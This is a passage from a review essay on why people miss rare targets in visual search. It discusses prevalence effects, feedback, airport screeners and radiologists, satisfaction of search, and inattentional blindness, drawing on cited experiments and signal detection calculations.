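Dewis and colleagues found that people reported more mind wandering at low prevalence after displays with a target, but found no clear difference after displays without one. This is puzzling because people can't know in advance which kind of display is coming, so if low prevalence makes their minds drift, they should report more mind wandering after both kinds. The outcome of the search may have influenced the report. Someone who has just found a T feels that they were paying attention, while someone who hasn't noticed anything is freer to say that they weren't. In that case, some of the link between wandering and missing would arise because missing a target makes people more likely to report mind wandering. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers assigned prevalence at random but could only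 ask people about mind wandering.

Response times also don't fit well with the idea that mind wandering explains nearly all of the low-prevalence effect. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to say "no" correctly, but people said "no" faster when targets were rare. If rarity worked mainly by making people's minds wander, it should have slowed them down.

Dewis and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They think that rarity causes some misses through mind wandering and also has an effect of its own. They add that their questions may have drawn people's attention back to the task, in which case ordinary mind wandering does more harm than they measured. That seems plausible, and their evidence supports treating inattention as one important cause, but not as the primary one. The lowest prevalence they tested was also 10%, and boredom might matter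 more in a job where targets appear once a month.

### When nobody reveals the answer

People sometimes become more ready to report targets when targets are rare, whereas all the explanations so far assume they become less ready. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots fell from half of the dots to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge harmless ones unethical. Neither warning people about this shift nor paying them to resist it prevented it. Levari and colleagues named the shift prevalence-induced concept change.

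Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback could determine which way people's judgments shifted. They tested 60 people online with similar dots and analysed data from 51. Each person judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. After the first 200 dots in each series, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without announcement. People then became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback, and more lenient when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

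Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. The inspector with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion has miss and false alarm rates of 11%. In 100 items at 50% prevalence, this inspector says "yes" 50 times and makes about five errors of each kind. At 10% prevalence, the same inspector says "yes" about 18 times and makes about one miss and nine or ten false alarms.

When targets become rare, an inspector who gets no feedback can notice only that they are saying "yes" less often. They might take this as a sign that they have become too strict, and naturally correct by saying "yes" more readily. An inspector who gets feedback learns that nine in ten of their errors are false alarms, and naturally corrects by saying "yes" less readily. The inspector's own judgment hadn't changed in either case, and they may make the adjustment without being aware of it.

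The order of the two series also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened their idea of a rounded shape as such shapes grew rare. Those who began with feedback kept the strict habits it had taught them and did not widen theirs. With feedback, people at low prevalence also sometimes rejected even the bluest dots, which a stricter view of borderline colours doesn't explain. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a lower quitting threshold, or hurry, is partly responsible.

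Feedback makes a similar difference in visual search, according to Cox's (2026) conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. People looked for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 who got feedback missed more targets at low prevalence. The 98 who didn't showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. This agrees with the driving experiment and with the pooled results of Caruso and colleagues, where the effect was also larger with feedback.

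People can miss more of the rarer targets even when they never learn of their mistakes, as participants did in experiments by Fleck and Mitroff, Becker and colleagues, and Dewis and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues' results may have differed because prevalence fell from 50% to 10% without notice. Fleck and Mitroff told participants the prevalence before each block, and each person in Dewis's experiment met only one prevalence throughout, so they never saw their "yes" answers become less frequent. This guess fits the experiments but needs a direct test. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches at low prevalence with feedback and shifted in neither direction without it, so people without feedback don't always start counting more things as targets.

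Most inspection jobs give more feedback on false alarms than on misses. A screener who stops a harmless bag finds out within minutes, but one who lets a gun through normally hears nothing. A radiologist learns from follow-up tests that a recalled woman is healthy, but a missed cancer may come to light months later and in another clinic. With this kind of feedback, the inspector who makes ten or eleven errors in 100 items at 10% prevalence would learn of all the false alarms but not the miss. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, that should push people towards "no" at least as strongly as full feedback does. None of these experiments tested this, though, and Lyu and colleagues say the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown.

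When inspectors never learn about their misses or false alarms, the danger may be false alarms rather than misses. As targets become rarer, inspectors might keep reporting at nearly the old rate by counting milder cases. This is most likely when the category has no clear boundary, as with unethical requests. Their supervisor would see a steady number of reports and have no way to tell that there were fewer targets to find.

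## Studies of airport screeners and radiologists with rare targets

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, looking for things nobody had trained them to find. Radiologists might cope better with rare targets, because they have spent years learning what tumours look like and know the harm a missed one can do. But they might also cope worse, because a breast radiologist says "no" to almost every mammogram, year after year, and so has had far more practice at finding nothing than a student gets in an hour.

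Caruso and colleagues note that Horowitz's 2017 pooled analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected their criterion or sensitivity. But it drew on only 13 publications, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Newly trained airport officers

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) ran the most direct test on airport staff, reported in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. They tested 125 American officers who had just finished training, in two experiments that were part of the officers' final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags for threats in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers did not learn whether their answers were right. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got feedback. In the fifth, the rate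 returned to 5% or less.

The officers found a larger share of the threats when threats were common, so their training had not removed the low-prevalence effect. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and their criterion had shifted towards "yes". The effect of a short burst of frequent targets with feedback seems to have carried over into the search for rare ones.

The blocks ran in a fixed order, which leaves some room for other explanations. The officers had more practice by the fourth and fifth blocks, and the block with frequent threats also included feedback. But practice should mainly make people better at telling threats from harmless objects, and it is less clear why it would make them readier to say "yes". Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) randomised the order in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their 102 students, searching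 for a T among Ls, found more of the rare targets in a session that included extra trials with frequent targets and feedback than in one that did not.

The officers were new, so the experiment gives evidence about training but not about experience. They also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than on an ordinary shift. The 5% prevalence was about 15,000 times the rate at which American screeners find guns in carry-on items. Since these officers already missed more threats at 5% than at 50%, there is little reason to expect the effect to vanish at a checkpoint, but the experiment can't show how large it is there.

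### Radiologists who rated their confidence

Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, had readers interpret chest X-rays at prevalences between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect of prevalence on the readers' accuracy. Much of the apparent contradiction with the baggage studies comes from the measure of accuracy.

The readers rated how confident they were that an abnormality was present, rather than answering "yes" or "no". Researchers can use such ratings to calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate at every cut-off, first counting only the most confident ratings as "yes", then including slightly less confident ones, and so on. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets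 a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

The area depends only on how the images rank against each other. If a reader becomes more sceptical when abnormalities are rare and lowers every rating by ten points, the ranking stays the same and so does the area. In the signal detection model,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

which contains d′ but not c. An inspector with d′ = 2.5 has an area of 0.96 whatever the criterion. If this inspector minimises total errors, the miss rate is 19% at 28% prevalence and 62% at 2%, and the area under the curve is 0.96 at both. A study that reports only the area would find no effect of prevalence.

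Gur's result agrees with what psychologists found later, that rarity mostly moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity alone. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. Readers who gave up early at low prevalence would have overlooked some abnormalities entirely and rated those images as normal, which would have lowered the area under the ROC curve. There was no sign of a large drop, so readers probably searched about as thoroughly at 2% as at 28%.

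They may have done so because they knew they were taking part in a study. A radiologist in a laboratory assumes somebody has chosen the images for a reason, and may go on expecting abnormalities through a long run of normal ones. Copying the clinic's prevalence in a laboratory is hardly practical, because a set with 50 cancers at 0.3% prevalence would take one reader about 500 hours at the pace of Evans's radiologists, who read 100 cases in about three hours.

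Littlefair and colleagues tested how expectations affect radiologists by giving three groups the same chest X-rays but telling each group something different about how many were abnormal. According to a paper on blood cells by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, what the radiologists were told made no significant difference to the share of abnormal X-rays they detected, but their specificity (the share of normal X-rays they correctly passed) fell. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite the study as evidence that knowing the prevalence can affect expert decisions. It shows an effect on false alarms, but gives only weak support for the idea that expecting few abnormalities makes radiologists miss more of them.

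### Cancers hidden among real patients

Evans and colleagues tested radiologists who believed they were reading real patients' mammograms. Fourteen breast radiologists at a large academic hospital, with 5 to 30 years of experience, agreed to take part. One of the researchers, a radiologist, picked 100 old cases. Fifty contained cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, the team inserted these cases into the hospital's routine screening work under fictitious names. Each case was inserted once, so only one radiologist read it. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as out of place, although anyone who tried to file a final abnormal report on one then learned that it had been inserted.

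The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |
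| c, calculated from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. One of the seven was a 10-millimetre patch of small calcium deposits (calcifications) in the breast of a 56-year-old woman. Some of the laboratory readers had already seen some of the cases in the clinic, but the pattern held when those readings were left out. It also held when the only clinic readings counted were those by the six radiologists who took part in both halves.

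The difference in misses is statistically significant, though the difference in false alarms isn't. But fifty cancers is a small sample. The standard 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 15 in 50 runs from about 19% to 44%, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger than 18 points.

A stricter criterion explains only part of that gap. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory d′ of 1.79 and become just strict enough to cut their false alarms from 27% to 20%, their misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%. The remaining 13 points appear in the calculation as a loss of sensitivity. That loss might be due to chance, since the clinic d′ is based on only 100 readings. Or the radiologists might have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, either because they expected to find nothing or because a working day has more interruptions than a laboratory session.

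The main weakness of the design is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any rival explanation must show why radiologists would miss more cancers when they think they are treating patients than when they know they are in an experiment. Motivation should have the opposite effect. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but it doesn't address the consequences of a false alarm. Recalling a woman in the clinic means more tests and some days of worry for her, while recalling a case in an experiment affects no patient. A radiologist could therefore demand more evidence in the clinic even if cancer were just as common there.

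The ideal comparison would have raised the prevalence in the clinic to 50%, or even 10%, but radiologists would have noticed at once. As a more practical alternative, Evans and colleagues suggest inserting the same cases both at screening and at the later stage where doctors examine women who have been called back. Radiologists know that cancer is much more common at that stage. The two settings would still differ, but both would involve what the radiologists took to be real patients.

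The experiment can support a comparison between the two settings, since the cancers were the same in both, but the 30% isn't an estimate of how many cancers the hospital misses in its ordinary work. The cancers were harder to find than usual because some of the 50 came from mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before another screen detected the cancer. The normal cases may have been harder than usual too, since the radiologists reported 20% of them as abnormal, while the Dutch figures on first screens imply that radiologists there recalled only about 5% of all women.

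Inserting the cases also raised the prevalence, whose effect the researchers wanted to measure. For 50 extra cancers to raise it from 0.3% to 1%, the radiologists must have read roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms in those nine months, with about 21 cancers among them, so the inserted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. Evans and colleagues think such a small change in prevalence is unlikely to have influenced the radiologists. However, detection in the phone game kept falling steeply below 1%, which gives some reason to doubt this. If the change did influence the radiologists, they probably found a slightly larger share of cancers than they would have at the usual 0.3%.

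### Experts who read cells

Some of the same researchers had already reported in 2011 that cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. As in mammography, very few of the people screened have the disease. The cytologists got no feedback during the experiment, so feedback can't have made them more reluctant to call a smear abnormal. They presumably knew from their daily work that abnormal smears are uncommon.

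In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) compared how well 21 experts and 25 novices judged whether photographs of white blood cells showed a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. The experts were mostly medical technologists, and all of them examined blood smears as part of their work. The novices had to pass two rounds of practice first, while the experts went straight to the main task. Nobody told either group how common blasts would be.

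Each person judged 360 cells with feedback after every answer and 360 without. In both halves, blasts made up 50% of the first 120 cells and 20% of the remaining 240. The experts were more accurate, at 79.7% against 67.7%. With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rarer, but neither changed its criterion significantly without it.

The experts shifted their criterion less than the novices did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that experience gives experts stable expectations, which a few hundred trials don't easily change. Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation. When targets become rare, the error-minimising criterion moves further for people with a lower d′. At 20% prevalence, a novice with a d′ of about 0.7 should move the criterion from 0 to about 1.9, while an expert with a d′ of about 1.6 should move it only to about 0.9. Experts would therefore be expected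 to shift less even if they responded to rarity in the same way as novices. On this account, experience helps by making targets easier to recognise, which gives experts less reason to rely on how common targets are.

Among the experts, more experience made little difference. Nine examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year and nine examined fewer than 500, and both groups became significantly stricter with feedback. With so few people, only a large difference between the groups would have shown up.

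When half of the cells were blasts, experts who started without feedback had a criterion of 0.37, while novices who started without feedback were close to neutral, at 0.04. Lyu and colleagues think the experts may have brought this caution from laboratories where blasts are rarer, although the researchers don't know how common blasts are there. For someone with a d′ of 1.6, a criterion of 0.37 means missing about a third of the targets, compared with about a fifth at a neutral criterion. If the caution does come from their work, it led the experts to miss more blasts even in a set of images where blasts weren't rare.

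It also helps to explain why feedback matters much more in this experiment than in the clinic. A radiologist already knows that nearly all mammograms are normal, without being told after each one. In an earlier experiment with blood cells, Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence at the start of each block and gave no feedback, and both experts and novices became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rare. The researchers analysed the answers with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two boundaries. Novices mainly changed their starting point, so they leaned towards "no" before looking at the cell. Experts mainly changed the rate at which they gathered evidence, as if the same cell looked less like a blast when they expected few blasts.

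If the experts' habits come from past experience, they should be slow to change when the real prevalence changes. A radiologist who moves from a referral hospital to a general clinic, or who works through the start of an epidemic, may keep a criterion that suited the old setting. The blood-cell experiment suggests that a change in prevalence alone isn't enough to correct it.

### Detection over a reading session

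Records of real screening cover far more patients than any experiment can. They are mainly useful for studying whether readers also miss findings because they tire while working through images that are almost all normal. In the older vigilance experiments, people detected fewer signals the longer they watched.

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, working in batches. If both go through a batch in the same order, they are most tired when they reach the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, tested whether reversing the second reader's order would help. They randomised batches at 46 screening centres over about a year, with nearly 1.2 million women and 360 readers.

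Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so the trial rules out an improvement of more than about 5% in the number of cancers found. They recalled about 4% of women with both orders.

This result could mean either that readers don't get worse over a batch or that two readers already compensate for each other's lapses. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's readings to examine how performance changed over a session. They found that readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, while the share of cancers detected did not change significantly. The researchers warn that well-established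 laboratory findings may not carry over to expert work.

Their warning is well founded for fatigue within a session, but rarity could still affect these readers, because cancer was equally rare throughout. Batches typically contained about 35 women, so nearly three-quarters of batches would have had no detectable cancer. A reader who had become strict through years of such batches would be strict from the first mammogram to the last, and an analysis of changes over the session would not detect that strictness.

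A small shift towards "no" could also produce fewer false alarms with a detection rate that appears steady. Suppose a reader recalls 4% of healthy women and finds 85% of the cancers. If she becomes slightly stricter and recalls only 3.6% of healthy women, the signal detection model predicts that she will still find about 84% of the cancers. Her false alarms would fall by a tenth, but the drop of about one percentage point in detection would be hard to notice even in a very large set of records. The records can therefore rule out the steep decline expected from vigilance experiments, but not a slight change of criterion.

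### Why nobody knows the true miss rate

The trial's main result was the number of cancers found, rather than the share missed. Randomisation made the two groups of women nearly identical, so any difference in cancers found had to come from the reading order, and the researchers didn't need to know how many cancers had gone unnoticed. Outside a randomised trial, the number of missed cancers matters and is very difficult to establish.

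Women whom a radiologist doesn't recall get no follow-up tests, so a missed cancer is found only later, through symptoms or at the next screen. Even then, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because the tumour may have been too small to see, or may not have existed, at the earlier mammogram.

Reviewers therefore go back to the earlier mammograms. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* sorts cancers into four categories. "True" cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, "minimal-signs" cancers showed only minor, nonspecific abnormalities there, "missed" cancers were visible but overlooked, and "occult" cancers don't show on mammograms even at diagnosis. The boundary between minimal signs and a miss is a matter of judgement. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*,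 up to half of the cancers in such reviews have visible findings on earlier mammograms, but these range from obvious tumours to marks that look benign.

Estimates of missed cancers depend on what the reviewers know. Someone who knows where the tumour later appeared will look at that spot and may see a shadow that no sensible reader would have acted on. Evans and colleagues mention estimates from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the reviewer had seen the later mammogram before judging the earlier one. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome may still have a more liberal criterion than the original radiologist, because the review set contains an unusually high proportion of cancers.

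The miss rate in the Dutch screening data depends heavily on the definition of a miss. At first screens, it is about 20% if every cancer that doctors diagnosed before the next round counts as a miss, and about 6% if only the quarter that reviewers blamed on the radiologists counts. Both rates would be higher if they included tumours that were visible at one screen but that radiologists found only at the next.

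Even with an agreed definition, there are too few cancers to measure most individual radiologists well. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year at a prevalence of 0.6% sees about 30 cancers. A radiologist who misses 10% of them would miss only three fewer a year than one who misses 20%, a difference well within the range of chance. Screening programmes can compare the two readers of the same mammogram, but this reveals only the cancers that one reader found and the other overlooked. If rarity makes all readers more reluctant to flag a mammogram, they will often overlook the same difficult cancers.

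Planting known cases, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids these problems, and they suggest doing it routinely to check quality. They had to invent names, dates of birth and medical records for every case, and stop each one from producing an official report. A harder problem is that the planted cancers must also be rare, or the check won't measure how people perform when cancers are rare. The 50 cancers planted over nine months give a rough estimate for the whole practice, but each radiologist got only three or four. Giving every radiologist 50 at the same rate would have taken more than ten years.

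## Radiologists who miss a second or an unexpected abnormality

Trained readers also overlook abnormalities for reasons that have little to do with rarity. A radiologist who has just found a broken rib may miss a small tumour on the same X-ray. Missing a further abnormality after finding one is called satisfaction of search, and psychologists also call it a subsequent search miss. A radiologist checking a patient's lungs may also miss a large tumour in the breast. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible object because attention is on another task.

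### A second abnormality on the same X-ray

The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of satisfaction of search to W. J. Tuddenham in 1962 and M. J. Smith in 1967. Tuddenham and Smith thought that a radiologist looks for the meaning of an image, usually a diagnosis, and that once a first abnormality supplies one, the radiologist feels satisfied and stops looking.

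Nobody tested this in a laboratory for almost thirty years. Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa then developed what became the standard design, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took images with a real ("native") abnormality and made copies with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. A nodule is a small round spot that can be an early lung cancer. Radiologists read both versions. The native abnormality was identical in both, so if readers detected it less well when the nodule was there, the nodule must have been the cause. Rarity can't explain such a loss, because the native abnormality is equally common in both conditions.

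Researchers have since found the effect in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and in scans of people with multiple injuries. Adamo and colleagues say it may account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, used the same matched design with pictures that people without medical training could search. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest, chosen to mimic some properties of dense breast tissue. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a faint face, or both. Participants clicked on every face they could find and had an average of 30 seconds per scene. They found the easy faces about 95% of the time, whether or not a faint one was also present, but the easy faces made the faint ones harder to find.

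| | Faint face found when alone | Same face found when an easy one was also there |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people without medical training | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The radiologists' loss looks larger, but each of them saw only six faint faces in each condition, so one face changed a radiologist's detection rate by 17 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that radiologists are affected too, though the size of their loss may be different on real medical images.

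The effect is hard to measure. Psychologists often count only the pictures in which someone found the easy target first, since the theories are about what happens after a first find. This excludes the pictures in which people spotted the faint target first, which tend to be those where it was easiest to see. In the remaining pictures the faint target is harder to see than average, so people would seem to do worse even if the first find had no effect on them.

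Becker, Anderson and Brascamp published a correction for this in 2020. In the forest experiment, people without medical training found 58 of every 100 faint faces that were alone. When they found both faces in a scene, they found the faint one first about 12% of the time. If finding the easy face did no harm, we would expect about 51 finds after the easy face and 42 misses, a detection rate of 55%, but the observed rate was 46%. The correction reduces the loss from 12 points to 9, so most of the loss is real. Adamo and colleagues calculated the effect in four ways on one older data set and got effect sizes from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations. Laboratory figures from before these corrections are probably too high.

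### Whether radiologists stop looking

Eye tracking shows that radiologists often look straight at the abnormality they miss, although the name "satisfaction of search" suggests that they stop searching too early.

In *Mechanism of satisfaction of search* (Samuel and colleagues, 1995), eight radiologists read chest images while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The radiologists detected simulated nodules less well on images that also contained native abnormalities. Their eyes landed on most of the nodules they missed, about 90% according to Adamo and colleagues. They looked at the missed nodules for a long time when the image had no other abnormality, but only briefly when it had one. They had evidently kept searching after they found the first abnormality, but examined what they came across next less thoroughly.

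The simulated nodules in Samuel's study did not impair the detection of native abnormalities, whereas Berbaum's group had found that simulated nodules did. The two results are compatible if the more obvious abnormality makes the subtler one harder to detect, regardless of which is simulated. Samuel's team concluded that the effect is an important source of error for subtle abnormalities but not for obvious ones.

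Berbaum's group also found little sign that radiologists looked less at other abnormalities when there was a nodule. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists looked at the native abnormalities they missed for an average of 7.8 seconds when there was a nodule and 7.5 seconds when there wasn't. Most of these misses therefore seem to be failures to recognise something the radiologist has looked at, which also happens with rare targets.

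A radiologist who looks at a shadow for eight seconds and doesn't report it may have judged it harmless or never recognised it as a possible abnormality. To distinguish the two, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe aloud what they were looking at as they read 58 chest X-rays (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*). The commentary suggested that more of the misses were failures of recognition, and fewer were mistaken judgements, than gaze times alone had implied. But talking also reduced the satisfaction-of-search effect itself, perhaps because it made people search more deliberately, so the commentary may not reflect how they normally read X-rays.

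There is also evidence that readers do cut their search short, and that some early studies could not have detected it. Several compared the total time radiologists spent on images with one and with two abnormalities, and found no difference. But the total includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality, which can hide a shorter search afterwards. This seems to have happened in a study of chest CT, which produces a stack of cross-sections (slices) that the radiologist scrolls through. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2012), readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, according to Hollingworth and colleagues. Their total time did not differ significantly. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists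 may behave differently.

Hollingworth and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the time people spent reporting a face. People without medical training who missed a faint face searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face in the scene and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face first. People who stopped searching sooner after finding a first face also tended to miss more faint faces because of the effect, although the correlation (r = −0.32) accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people.

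Stopping sooner was partly rational in this experiment. Of the 60 scenes that each person saw, 12 had both faces, 24 had only an easy face, 12 had only a faint face and 12 had none. Once people had found an easy face, the chance that the scene also held a faint one was one in three. If they had searched for a while without finding an easy face, that chance was about one in two. The participants didn't know these numbers, but they may have learned roughly how often a second face turned up. In an earlier study by Stothart and Brockmole (2019), people who were more inclined to expect a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

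Finding one abnormality may lead radiologists to miss another partly because of low prevalence, since second abnormalities are usually rarer than first ones. A radiologist who expects at most one abnormality per patient has a reason to stop searching after finding it, much like someone who has seen a long run of normal images. Low prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the missed abnormalities that radiologists looked at for several seconds.

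The two sets of results may also differ because the studies used different kinds of images. A reader can look over most of a single chest X-ray in half a minute, but a CT scan has dozens of slices, and a face hidden in foliage could be anywhere in the picture. People can't easily tell when such a search is complete, so they have more chance to stop too soon. Only a study that varied the images while tracking readers' eyes could test this.

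Radiologists may miss an abnormality even when they haven't found another one first. Doctors use contrast material in abdominal X-rays to make the intestines show up. Radiologists report abnormalities outside the intestines less often on these images than on plain X-rays, as Berbaum, Franken and colleagues note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*. The contrast material isn't an abnormality, so seeing it shouldn't make radiologists feel satisfied that they have found something. Researchers have suggested that the bright areas draw attention away from the rest of the image.

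### Stricter judgement in later chest studies

The effect of an added nodule on chest readings seems to have changed over time. In early experiments with X-ray film, radiologists found fewer of the abnormalities already in the image when a nodule was added, but raised about as many false alarms, so the nodule made them worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. In later experiments with computed radiography, which produces digital images, false alarms tended to fall along with hits because the nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. In one of these, *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule.

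For example, suppose a radiologist finds 80% of native abnormalities and wrongly reports an abnormality in 10% of normal images, which gives a d′ of 2.1. When a nodule is added, the radiologist finds only 70% of them. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ falls to 1.8, as in the film experiments. If they fall to about 5.5%, d′ stays the same and only the criterion becomes stricter, as in the later experiments.

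Nobody knows why this changed. According to Adamo and colleagues, a change in how long radiologists spent on the images doesn't seem to be the reason. Digital images, different training and a different generation of radiologists are all possible reasons, and the experiments can't separate them.

The later version of the effect resembles the low-prevalence effect, since both make people stricter about what they report without making them worse at seeing it. But in the 2015 study, half of the images had a native abnormality, and both conditions used the same images. Radiologists became stricter because of the nodule, not because abnormalities had become less common.

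### How finding one target hides another

Psychologists began studying these misses with volunteers in about 2010, when Fleck, Samei and Mitroff asked young adults to search for Ts among Ls. Some Ts were darker and easier to see, and people missed more of the faint ones when a dark one was also present. The effect therefore isn't limited to radiologists or medical images. It also doesn't seem to depend on stopping the search early, since people usually kept searching after they found the first T.

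One explanation is that the first target uses up mental resources needed to find the second. People missed fewer second targets when Cain and Mitroff (2013) removed the first from the display as soon as it was found. They may no longer have had to keep the first target in working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. In another experiment, Cain and colleagues ended the search when people found one target, then showed the same display again a few displays later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they found targets that had been alone from the start.

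Attention also takes time to recover. When people see pictures in quick succession, they often miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, which is called the attentional blink. Adamo and colleagues found that this could also happen in an ordinary visual search, when someone's eyes landed on the second target within that interval. The attentional blink can explain only some of radiologists' misses, since they often take much longer than half a second to reach the next abnormality.

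Another explanation is that finding a target makes people look for similar ones. Biggs and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage and close to 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when they were the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and they missed the fewest when the two targets were identical. Someone who has just found a pistol may therefore be more likely to notice another pistol than a knife. But people still missed some identical second targets, so similarity can't explain the whole effect.

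Berbaum's group found a similar pattern in X-rays of patients with several injuries. The effect caused fewer missed fractures when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. This might be because minor fractures resemble each other, or because a major fracture takes up more of the radiologist's attention. The researchers didn't measure how similar the fractures looked, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

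Adamo and colleagues (2021) combine these explanations in an attentional template theory. They suggest that when someone finds a target, working memory holds it for a while as a template, which takes up capacity and directs attention to similar objects. The template's influence weakens over time, which would explain why people who search for longer after finding the first target miss fewer second targets. The theory predicts that the advantage for second targets that resemble the first should shrink as the search continues, which experiments could test. Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is largely untested. Because it was designed to fit existing results, its agreement with them is weak evidence.

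### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is best known from a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, who asked people to count the passes in a film of a ball game. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the middle of the game. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. The gorilla was the size of a matchbox, about 48 times as large as the average nodule.

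Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report seeing the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Radiologists also miss many second abnormalities after looking at them. People with no medical training missed the gorilla at an even higher rate on the same task.

Reporting gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job, so radiologists who miss one would not necessarily miss something medically important. They may also find unexpected abnormalities easier to notice than a gorilla. Experiments by Most and colleagues in 2001 showed that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to. A tumour is more like a lung nodule than a gorilla is, at least to someone who has spent years looking for signs of disease.

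### A breast tumour in the lung scan

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used real abnormalities instead of a gorilla. They asked fifty radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres on a practice scan and six experimental chest scans. The last scan came from a patient who had lung nodules, a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across and enlarged lymph nodes (lymphadenopathy). The tumour appeared on 17 of the scan's 66 slices. Afterwards, the researchers asked the radiologists whether this last scan had shown signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes.

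Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) had not noticed the breast tumour, and 15 (30%) had not noticed the lymph nodes. These figures may be slightly low, because direct questions can prompt people to claim they saw something they hadn't. Two of the 17 who said they had seen signs of breast cancer had just said they hadn't noticed any other medically relevant findings. Counting those two as misses raises the figure for the tumour to 70%.

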